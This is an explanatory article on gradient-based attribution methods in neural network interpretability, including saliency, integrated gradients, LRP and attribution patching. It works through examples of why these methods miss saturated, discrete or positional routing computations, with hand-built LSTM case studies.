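# Why gradient attributions miss discrete routing and positional computations in neural networks

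## What a gradient attribution measures

A neural network converts an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical weights come from training. Gradient attribution methods explain a single output by scoring how much each part of the input, or of the network, contributed to it. They compute each score from a derivative, the rate at which the output changes when that part changes very slightly.

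The methods take little compute and work on almost any network, and both engineers and safety researchers use them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution to study why language models produce misaligned text. *The Point of No Return* (2026) ranks a model's internal components by a gradient score to find those behind a deceptive turn in its reasoning.

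Some computations, however, do not respond to very small changes. A network that finds the largest of ten numbers gives the same answer after each number moves by a thousandth, unless two of them nearly tie. The problem is worst in routing, the part of a computation that determines where information comes from or which component handles it, rather than what the information is. Routing is often a choice among options, which a derivative can measure poorly.

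### From slope to score

A derivative is the slope of a function at one point. It gives a good estimate of the effect of a small change in the input, but the estimate can be badly wrong for a large change. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has a slope of 6 at $x = 3$. Moving $x$ from 3 to 3.01 raises $f$ by about $6 \times 0.01 = 0.06$. Moving $x$ from 3 to 0 would lower $f$ by 18 if the slope stayed at 6, but $f$ falls by only 9.

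The oldest gradient attribution for deep networks uses the unmodified gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear image classifier, where the weight on each pixel measures that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, so the paper uses its best linear approximation near the given image, with the derivatives as the weights. The absolute value of the derivative at each pixel gives a *saliency* map. One backward pass, the same procedure that computes derivatives during training, produces the whole map. The maps were informative enough to locate objects in a 2013 image competition with a 46.4% error rate, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, even though training used no location labels.

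Saliency measures sensitivity, which is not quite contribution. A pixel can have a steep slope and a value of zero. *Gradient × input* therefore multiplies the derivative by the feature's value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. More generally, one can multiply the gradient by the difference between the feature and a reference value, called the *baseline*. The estimate is exact for a linear function. For $x^2$ at 3, with a baseline of 0, it is 18, twice the true change. Integrated gradients (IG) give the correct 9 because they use the average gradient between the baseline and the input.

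Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP does not explicitly use derivatives. It starts from the output score and passes it backwards one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the scores at the input add up to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that in networks of piecewise-linear units, the basic LRP rule reduces to gradient × input, provided the sharing takes bias terms into account.

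### Patching, exact and estimated

The same question applies to a network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers that each component produces. *Activation patching* tests this more directly by replacing one activation with its value on another input, rerunning the rest of the model and recording the change in output.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example with two prompts for the language model GPT-2 Small. In both, John and Mary go to a store. One prompt ends "John gave the bag to", so the natural next word is "Mary". In the other, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". Nanda measures the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If copying a single activation from one run into the other shifts that difference from one name towards the other, the activation carries information about who gave the bag. This shift is a *finite effect* because it comes from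 replacing the activation rather than changing it slightly.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, state the definition for a component $n$, a clean prompt on which the behaviour occurs, and a second prompt that supplies the replacement. Write $L$ for the measured output. The finite effect is

$$I(n) = L(\text{clean run with } n \text{ patched}) - L(\text{clean run}).$$

*Attribution patching* estimates this quantity without rerunning anything:

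$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{patched}} - n_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n_{\text{clean}}}$$

This is the patched value minus the clean value, times the gradient at the clean value. Apart from its sign, it is gradient × input with an activation in place of the input and the other prompt's activation as the baseline. Nanda patches in the opposite direction, putting clean values into the other run, so he takes the gradient there. The direction can change the result considerably because the gradient is taken on the run being patched.

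Researchers accept an estimate because it takes far less compute. Activation patching needs one run of the model per component, while attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 1,200 attention heads (a kind of component explained below). Nanda calculates that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, a speedup of 30,000 times. Activation patching is infeasible for single neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes, one for each neuron at each position, for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights.

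In practice, the estimate serves as a filter. Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect, then patch those at the top of the list to measure their actual effects. An unimportant component with a high score does little harm, because patching it shows that its effect is small. A *false negative*, a component with a large finite effect but a small attribution score, ranks too low to be patched.

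The filter's accuracy varies more than its wide use might suggest. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found the estimate close for the outputs of individual heads but bad for large activations, such as the model's entire running state at one position. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, which suggests that a few exact patches could correct most of it. The estimate did worse in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which studies models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. For one of them, π0.5, estimated and exact effects were not significantly correlated (r = 0.089). Attribution patching predicted that altering the direction words in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any alteration, but the exact effect was negative.

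### Attention: where from, and what

Much of the routing in a language model happens in *attention*. A transformer, the standard design for such models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. An attention head moves information between positions. From the vector at each position it computes three new vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query at position $i$, multiplied with the key at position $j$, gives a score $s_{ij}$ for how well the two match. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

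$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

To compute its output at position $i$, the head averages the values at all available positions $j$, weighted by $A_{ij}$, and multiplies the result by a learned matrix.

An attention head's softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head blends all three positions. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 give the first position a weight of 0.99995. The softmax is smooth in both cases, but in the second the head effectively looks up one position and ignores the rest.

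*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes two separable operations in an attention head. The *query-key path* computes the attention weights, which determine where the head copies information from. The *value path* determines what the head copies from there and how that affects the output. The paper supports this separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to store every attention weight, then run again with the weights frozen at those values. In the attention-only models the paper studies, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. A gradient describes a linear function exactly, so in these models the difficulty for gradient attribution comes from the query-key path, not the value path.

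The John and Mary prompts show why that matters. Late in the computation, certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy a name to the end of the sentence, in much the same way whichever name it is. The pattern of attention weights makes the answer "Mary" rather than "John", and that pattern depends on a query carrying the information that John's name has already occurred twice.

### Four ways to miss a choice

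An attribution can fail to register a choice in four distinct ways, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest failure is a *zero gradient*. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network with two inputs and a ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and outputs zero for negative ones. When both inputs are 0, the network outputs 0.5. When both are −1, the ReLU outputs zero and the network's output drops to 0.1. The inputs caused the drop, but the derivative with respect to each is zero at −1 because a small change to either input leaves the ReLU's output at zero. The index of the largest item in a list also has a zero derivative with respect to the items, except at ties. Multiplying a zero derivative by the size of the input or of a patch still gives zero.

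*Saturation* causes a similar failure. The derivative exists and is not zero, but it is tiny because the unit or softmax has levelled off. Suppose an attention head can attend to two tokens and the first scores 8 points higher, giving it a weight of 0.9997. A patch that shifts the difference by 16 points, so that the second token leads by 8, changes the first token's weight by almost −1. The slope at the starting point is about 0.0003, so attribution patching predicts a change of about −0.005, too small by a factor of nearly 200. Kramár and colleagues identified two common sources of false negatives in attribution patching: saturated attention and components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

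The error also depends on the direction of the patch. If the patch starts from a tie and ends at a lead of 8, it starts where the slope is steepest, and the estimate is four times too large. Nanda considers this the tolerable kind of error because a check will catch it. Adding the curvature at the starting point doesn't help much on a plateau, where the curvature is as small as the slope. In the two-token example, it changes the estimate from −0.005 to about −0.05, still a twentieth of the true effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tests second-order corrections of this general kind, which address errors that come from a bending curve. The basic version takes two backward passes per head, where the plain estimate takes one.

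An *uninformative gradient* is harder to notice than a small one. It can be large, but it does not reflect which option won. For example, a network might compare two numbers by computing $a - b$ and answering "first" if the result is positive. The derivatives of $a - b$ are 1 and −1 for every pair of numbers, so the saliency map is the same for 5 against 3 as for 3 against 5. Gradient × input gives 5 and −3 in the first case and 3 and −5 in the second. Only the sum of these values shows which number won, and that sum is just the output, $a - b$.

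Gradient × input has a related defect when applied to max-pooling, an operation in image networks that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. As Simonyan and colleagues explain, the gradient passes only to the largest input. If the inputs are 3 and 2.9, the first gets a score of 3 and the second gets 0. But setting the first to zero would lower the output by only 0.1, because the output would then be 2.9. If the second input were −50 instead, the scores would be the same, but setting the first to zero would lower the output by 3, thirty times as much.

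The last problem is the *excluded path*, which comes from how an analyst sets up the attribution, not from the shape of the function. Freezing the attention weights makes the remaining computation easy to divide up, but it also guarantees that queries and keys get no credit for setting those weights. Position can also be excluded, though less obviously. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, each place in the sequence has its own vector, which acts on the queries and keys, and some heads use it to fetch the previous token almost regardless of what that token is. An attribution that scores only the words can credit the previous word for what its position did. A more accurate derivative would not change that, because the attribution still wouldn't score position.

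## A clipped unit and a step: what the attribution axioms guarantee

The usual remedy for a zero gradient is to look at more than one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients (IG) for this purpose. Their example of the problem is a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The clipped unit outputs $x$ up to $x = 1$ and 1 for anything larger. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient × input gives the only input a score of 0. Using the slope at the baseline instead gives $1 \times 2 = 2$, which is twice the true change.

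IG moves the input along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the slope for each feature on the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i F(x' + \alpha\Delta)\,d\alpha, \qquad \Delta = x - x'$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the distance for feature $i$, $\partial_i F$ is the slope of the output with respect to that feature, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

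For the clipped unit, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so IG returns 1, which is the actual change. Lerma and Lucas (2022) get the same value in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) mistakenly get 2 in *Integrated Decision Gradients* because they leave the flat half of the path out of the average.

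### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify IG by axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have. They chose axioms because they could not find an experiment that separates a bad attribution from a bad model. For example, blanking out the highest-scoring pixels produces an image unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone.

*Sensitivity* has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this first part on the clipped unit. Second, a feature that the function does not depend on must get a score of zero.

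*Implementation invariance* requires equal scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradients satisfy it because of the chain rule: the derivative of a function is the same however a network breaks the function into steps. LRP and DeepLIFT, a related method from Shrikumar and colleagues, get past flat regions by using finite differences at each unit, and these can depend on the steps. Take the networks

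$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)),$$

which have the same output everywhere. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives those scores for one network but 2 and −1 for the other. The axiom suits questions about inputs. An analyst who wants to know which internal component does the work needs scores that do depend on the implementation.

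*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which lets a user read a score as an amount of output. *Linearity* requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

Path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input, are the only attribution methods that always satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the part of sensitivity that requires a zero score for any feature the function doesn't depend on. This follows from a theorem in the economics of cost sharing. Among methods that use a single path, only the one that uses a straight line also treats interchangeable features alike.

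IG can satisfy these axioms and still give zero to a feature that matters to a selection. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Since $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path, IG gives it the entire change of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. But resetting $x_2$ from 3 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so its finite effect is as large as that of $x_1$. The first half of sensitivity doesn't apply, because it covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in one feature, and every other axiom holds. The Shapley value, which switches features one at a time and averages over all possible orders, gives ½ to each. They call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective". It is less subjective for anyone searching for false negatives, because IG's zero for $x_2$ is a false negative, even though the function is continuous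 and the arithmetic is exact.

### Why completeness needs continuity

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output along the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right.

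That last integration is valid only if $g$ has no jumps. The proposition in the 2017 paper requires a function that is "differentiable almost everywhere", and a footnote adds that it must also be continuous everywhere. The footnote is needed because a step function has a derivative at every point but one. (Strictly, the exact condition is absolute continuity along the path, which also excludes some unusual continuous functions that increase despite having zero slope almost everywhere.) Networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling satisfy the condition, but an argmax or top-k choice does not.

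If a step replaces the ramp, the output is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The slope is zero along the path except at 0.5, where it is undefined, and a single point adds nothing to an integral. IG therefore returns 0 although the output changed by 1, which violates completeness. It also violates sensitivity, because the only feature that changed gets no attribution.

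The axioms also apply to functions with jumps. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that, for any function of a single feature, completeness and a zero score for irrelevant features together require that feature to get $F(x) - F(x')$. The proof doesn't assume continuity, so the axioms require a score of 1 for the step, but IG doesn't give it that score.

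IG can miss routing in a simple gate. Let $F(c, s)$ equal $c$ when $s$ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so that the selector $s$ determines whether the content $c$ gets through. Along IG's straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The content has a slope of 1 on only the second half of the path, so it scores 0.5. The selector has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so it scores 0. The missing 0.5 is the jump in the output when the gate opens. Resetting either feature to 0 would remove the whole output, so IG credits the content with half its finite effect and the selector with none.

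### Steep ramps and coarse samples

Many networks contain steep ramps instead of true steps. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* describes a network that learned to predict whether a point satisfies a set of linear constraints. In theory, the gradient should be zero on either side of the boundary. But the network learned a continuous approximation, and its saliency maps showed some attribution for many inputs. The maps still gave useful information about the features.

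On a steep ramp IG is correct in principle, but software computes the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. Take a sigmoid of slope 200 centred at 0.5:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-200(x - 0.5)}}$$

Between 0 and 1, its output rises by 1 to many decimal places. Nearly all of that rise, from 1% to 99%, happens within an interval of width 0.046. If we divide the path into 20 equal pieces and take the gradient at the middle of each, the samples are 0.05 apart. The slope is 50 at the centre, but only 1.33 at the two nearest samples, 0.475 and 0.525, and practically zero at the other 18. The estimated rise is therefore $(1.33 + 1.33)/20$, or about 0.13 instead of 1.

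With 40 midpoints the estimate is 0.71, and with 100 it is 0.998. The estimate can also be too high. The formula that Sundararajan and colleagues give takes the gradient at the end of each piece. With 20 pieces, one of those points falls exactly on 0.5, and the estimate is 2.5.

They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output and taking more steps if they do not. *Causal Integrated Gradients (2026)* reports the gap between the two for each sample as a measure of numerical error. The check takes little compute, and it catches the error on the sigmoid, where the total is 0.13 instead of 1. If the function has a true jump, adding integration steps never closes the gap, so a gap that does not shrink is evidence of a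 jump. Recurrent networks that use saturated gates as switches are an obvious place to run the check.

The completeness check can't detect steps that cancel. If the output steps up along the path and later steps down by the same amount, IG misses both, but its attributions still sum to the correct total. This can happen when a model switches to another component partway along the path and then switches back.

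Steepness also weakens a theoretical guarantee. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that any method with the properties above stays close to gradient × input if small changes to the model don't change the method's scores abruptly. Their bound on the difference is proportional to the model's greatest curvature, so it is zero for a linear model. For the sigmoid, the curvature reaches about 3,850, which makes the bound too loose to show how a method should account for a change of 1.

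### Repairs for ramps and for jumps

Extra samples help only where the output is changing, so Walker and colleagues concentrate them there. They first run the model at evenly spaced points along the path to see where its output changes, then distribute the gradient samples in proportion to the change. In one image example, 31 of 50 samples went to the first fifth of the path, where the score for the predicted class rose from 0 to 7.2.

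This repair works well on the sigmoid. Splitting the range into twenty equal intervals shows that the whole rise occurs in the two beside 0.5. Taking ten gradient samples in each of those two, weighted by the width they cover, brings the IG estimate to 1.00. Walker and colleagues report that the new sampling makes only a minor difference to IG on ordinary image classifiers, perhaps because few transitions there are narrow enough to fall between samples.

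Their method, Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), goes further. It also multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing along the path:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

IDG aims to discard gradients from saturated stretches, which Walker and colleagues found noisy. It beat IG and three other path methods across three models on ImageNet photographs, in tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores and track the output. Walker and colleagues also state that IDG keeps IG's axioms, including completeness and linearity, as long as the function never decreases. That can't be right, because the model appears twice in IDG's formula, so doubling the output quadruples the scores and breaks linearity. IDG also breaks completeness on the clipped unit, which never decreases.

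| Function | True change | Gradient × input | IG, exact | IG, 20 midpoints | IDG, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped unit, 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sigmoid of slope 200, 0 to 1 | 1 | about 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 33 |
| Step, 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The IDG score for a sigmoid is one sixth of its slope parameter. The score grows without limit as the sigmoid steepens, then drops to 0 when the sigmoid becomes a step. This may not matter in a heat map, where only the ranking of pixels within one image counts, but it means the scores can't be read as estimates of finite effects.

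IDG's weighting also misses inputs whose effects cancel. When $a$ and $b$ increase together from 0 to 5, the output of $a - b$ stays at 0, so IDG gives both inputs a score of 0, while IG gives $a$ a score of 5 and $b$ a score of −5.

True jumps need separate treatment. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) addresses credit scoring, where lenders must explain their decisions and often use ensembles of decision trees. A tree's output is constant between thresholds, so the gradient that IG integrates is zero there. The paper's method integrates gradients on the continuous stretches of the path and assigns credit separately at each jump. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that when a jump depends on one feature, that feature receives credit for the whole change in value. Where the path crosses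 the thresholds of several features at once, a Shapley calculation divides the change among them.

Under this rule the step gets its score of 1. In the gate, the selector gets the missing 0.5 and the scores add up again. But the 2020 paper describes jumps on planes perpendicular to the feature axes, like those in decision trees ("is income above 40,000?"). A network that picks the larger of two scores jumps along the diagonal where they are equal, so the jump can't be assigned to a single feature. Someone would also have to find the thresholds in a deep network, whereas a decision tree lists them.

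Taimeskhanov and Garreau avoid derivatives. They assign scores to functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build other models as sums of boxes. In the version they work through, a feature's score is the average output when that feature is held at its actual value and the others range evenly over all their values. For the open gate, the content and the selector each score 0.5. However, the score no longer describes the particular input. If the gate is closed, the content still scores 0.5, although changing it would not affect the output.

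### A flat region with nothing to explain

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which IG seems to fail without any jump. The network is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, the input is (0, 0) and the baseline is (−1, −1). The ReLU stays off along the entire path, so the gradient is zero and both features get an IG score of 0. Pramanik and colleagues count this as a failure because the inputs can affect the output, which would be 0.1 at (2.1, 0).

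The output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so IG has no difference to divide up, and completeness requires its scores to sum to zero. Whether some other change to the inputs would alter the output is a separate question, and the answer depends on the change. Moving $x_1$ alone, for example, has no effect until it passes 2. An analyst who cares about (2.1, 0) can use it as the baseline, and IG then correctly gives −0.1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

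HETA's own remedy doesn't solve the problem in this example. The method scores each token in a prompt by adding the curvature of the output with respect to that token to the change in the model's prediction when the token is masked. It then multiplies the sum by a measure of how much attention flows from the token to the position of interest. In the flat region of a ReLU, the curvature is zero, like the gradient. Masking by setting a value to zero, one of the paper's options, leaves (0, 0) unchanged. On the plateau of a smooth unit, curvature adds as little to HETA's score as it does to attribution patching. Only the masking term uses a finite change, and its value depends on what replaces the token.

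HETA may still be useful on language models, where it beat every other method that Pramanik and colleagues tested, but the size of its lead is hard to interpret. One of their tests joins a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question, then subtracts the attribution on the story from the attribution on the passage. HETA's scores are never negative and the test normalises them to sum to 1, so the result should not exceed 1, but Pramanik and colleagues report values from 4.25 to 5.10.

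### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Whether IG gives the right answer on the clipped unit also depends on which input change we want to explain. Its score of 1 is correct for the change from 0 to 2. Between 2 and 2.1 the output stays the same, so the gradient of zero is correct and IG's score is misleading.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) turns this observation into a general result. It considers a user who reads a feature's score to learn how the model behaves when that feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In each case, the user has two hypotheses and some rule for choosing between them based on the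 attribution.

Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity (no relation to the axiom) is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all models in the class that fit the hypothesis. For every attribution method that is complete and linear, and for every rule, the theorem states that

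$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the model and tosses a coin achieves equality. This is what "no better than random guessing" refers to.

The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the small window around the feature's current value, as a black image or an all-zero input normally does. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the window and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

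Three functions of one feature show why the result holds. The baseline is 0, the input is 1 and the window runs from 0.9 to 1.1. The first function is the straight line $F(x) = x$. The second rises to 1 at 0.9 and stays there. The third rises to 1.1 at 0.9 and then falls, passing through 1 at the input. All three equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1. Near the input, however, the first function is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling. The proof generalises this by changing the function outside the window to give the attribution any chosen value. Its counterexamples are continuous, so this problem with IG is separate from the one caused by jumps.

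A worst case over all possible models is by itself weak evidence about the models people train, and Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ between 25% and 50% of the time, for a suitable baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and moved features by up to 10% of their range. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

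The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete, and a companion result shows that the gradient detects local sensitivity perfectly if the window is small enough. It also does not cover linear models, on which most methods agree, or rule out using IG to account for the difference between the input and its baseline, since for a continuous function of one feature IG gives exactly that difference. The theorem is about what a user can't infer from a method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as IG does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) instead describes it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata together.

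Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead stating the task precisely and then testing it by running the model many times. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the model's slope never exceeds 1. The guarantee weakens as the permitted slope grows, and it disappears for functions with jumps, where a narrow spike can lie between any two test points. Hard routing is therefore difficult to test this way too, unless the analyst knows which alternatives to try.

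*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) takes up the suggestion. Its method learns a mask over a model's components by minimising a loss that the user chooses, and the paper argues that the theorem does not apply to this method. The method's ranking stays the same when every score shifts by a constant, so completeness does not constrain it. More importantly, the method optimises the user's task and not a quantity fixed in advance by axioms. The argument is sound, but it does not show that the ranking is correct, and a component that matters only in situations the loss never samples can still rank at the bottom.

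## Hand-built recurrent networks that count, match and stack brackets

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they had no experiment that could distinguish a bad attribution from a bad model. Building the model by hand makes such an experiment possible. Someone who chooses every weight knows how the network reaches its answer, so a wrong explanation must be the attribution method's fault. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, ran this test on recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The networks solved their tasks perfectly, but all five attribution methods (saliency, gradient × input, IG, LRP and occlusion) failed to produce the expected explanations. Occlusion blanks out one symbol at a time and records the change in output.

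The networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). At each step $t$, an LSTM updates a vector of memory cells $c_t$ and computes an output $h_t$ from it:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell, and the candidate $g_t$ is the new content. Three gates route information through the memory. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old memory stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes to the output. Each gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the current symbol and the previous output, so it lies between 0 and 1.

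Hao used three tasks. The first is to decide whether a string has more a's than b's, and the network keeps a counter that goes up for each a and down for each b. The second is to decide whether a string contains any of certain subsequences, meaning letters in a given order with anything in between. Hao built two networks for this task, one that uses counters and one that simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine whose next state depends only on its current state and the next symbol. The third is to determine which closing bracket can come next, given the beginning of a string of round and square brackets. This requires a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out.

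Hao deliberately saturated the gates because a counter has to keep its value. With a forget gate of 0.99, a count loses 63% of its value over 100 symbols. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, but with a large enough input its output rounds to 1. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) explains that in this limit, an LSTM becomes a discrete automaton whose memory cells hold whole numbers.

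When the forget gate saturates at 1, the derivative of the new memory with respect to the old is also 1, so the gradient passes back through the stored content undiminished. But the derivative of the gate with respect to its own inputs is practically zero, so gradient attribution assigns almost no credit to the inputs that opened the gate.

### Reading the top of a stack

In the bracket network, each opening bracket goes into the next free place on the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top bracket. To answer, the network needs the type of the top bracket, whichever place it occupies, and it gets this from the sign of a weighted sum.

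Suppose a round bracket is stored as +1 and a square one as −1, and the stack positions have weights 1, 2 and 4 from the bottom up. After "([(" the sum is $1 - 2 + 4 = 3$, which is positive, so the top bracket is round. When that bracket closes, the sum becomes $1 - 2 = -1$, so the top bracket is now square. The top bracket determines the sign because its weight exceeds the combined weights of all the brackets below it.

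A saturated tanh then turns the sum into +1 or −1. This step removes the gradient because the slope of tanh, $1 - \tanh^2$, is practically zero for a large positive or negative input, and every derivative of the answer with respect to a bracket contains that slope as a factor. Saliency, gradient × input and IG gave only zero scores on every example.

IG's failure needs a separate explanation, because exact IG scores can't all be zero if the output changed. The likely cause is the sampling problem described for steep sigmoids. For instance, $\tanh(1000x)$ makes almost all of its rise in the first hundredth of the path from 0 to 1. With 100 evenly spaced samples, the first at 0.01, IG estimates that rise as about 0.0000001.

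LRP did mark the matching bracket, because its sharing rule doesn't use the slope of the tanh. In the example with a sum of 3, the basic rule gives the top bracket 4/3 and the two below it −2/3 and 1/3.

### Two networks with the same answers

For the subsequence task, Hao removed symbols in the order of their scores and recorded the share of the string removed before the answer changed. A smaller share means a better attribution. Even the best possible order requires removing 42.7% of the string on average, because a string can contain several of the subsequences and all of them have to be broken.

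IG came close to this optimum on the counter network, at 47.5%, but needed 94.9% on the automaton network. Gradient × input needed 96.0% there, and removing symbols at random needed 96.1%, so both gradient methods did little better than random removal. In an automaton, a symbol matters only through its effect on the choice of the next state, and gradients capture that effect poorly when the choice is saturated.

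Occlusion needed only 52.6% on the automaton network, because it measures finite effects. Redundant input causes it a different problem. If the network detects an a followed by a b, removing any single letter from "abab" leaves the answer unchanged, so no letter stands out.

Critics often object that such removal tests confuse the model by damaging its input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on hand-built image networks in *AttributionLab*. They ranked attribution methods with Insertion, a test that adds pixels back in order of score, and compared the result with the true ranking. The correlation was 0.42, but it fell to 0.02 after they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours. The objection has little force here because Hao's networks are correct on every string, including shortened ones.

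IG's differing results for the two networks don't violate implementation invariance, because the networks agree only on strings. The networks receive each symbol as a vector, and IG's path from the baseline passes through vectors that correspond to no symbol, such as half an a, where the networks need not agree.

The gate from the previous section, with content $c$ and selector $s$, is a small example. The product $c \times s$ has the same output as the gate whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives each of the product's inputs ½, whereas it gave the gate's selector 0. The axiom therefore guarantees much less than it seems to for models that read text, because two models can return identical answers to every possible prompt and still get different attributions.

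The automaton network uses the symbols that complete a subsequence, so a ranking barely better than random reflects neither its mechanism nor its answers. The difference is therefore hard to defend on the grounds that an explanation should reflect the mechanism.

### Are trained networks this saturated?

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) object that findings from artificial models of this kind "may not be valid for real datasets". Hao's weights, for instance, may push the units much further into saturation than training would.

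Hao tested how much the degree of saturation matters by varying a parameter $u$ that controls it. At $u = 8$, the gradient × input attributions vanished, but the IG attributions did not. We would expect this from a single tanh. Its slope at an input of 8 is about 0.0000004, but $\tanh(8x)$ rises gradually enough between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ for ordinary sampling to capture the change. IG therefore fails only at much more extreme settings, like those in the bracket network.

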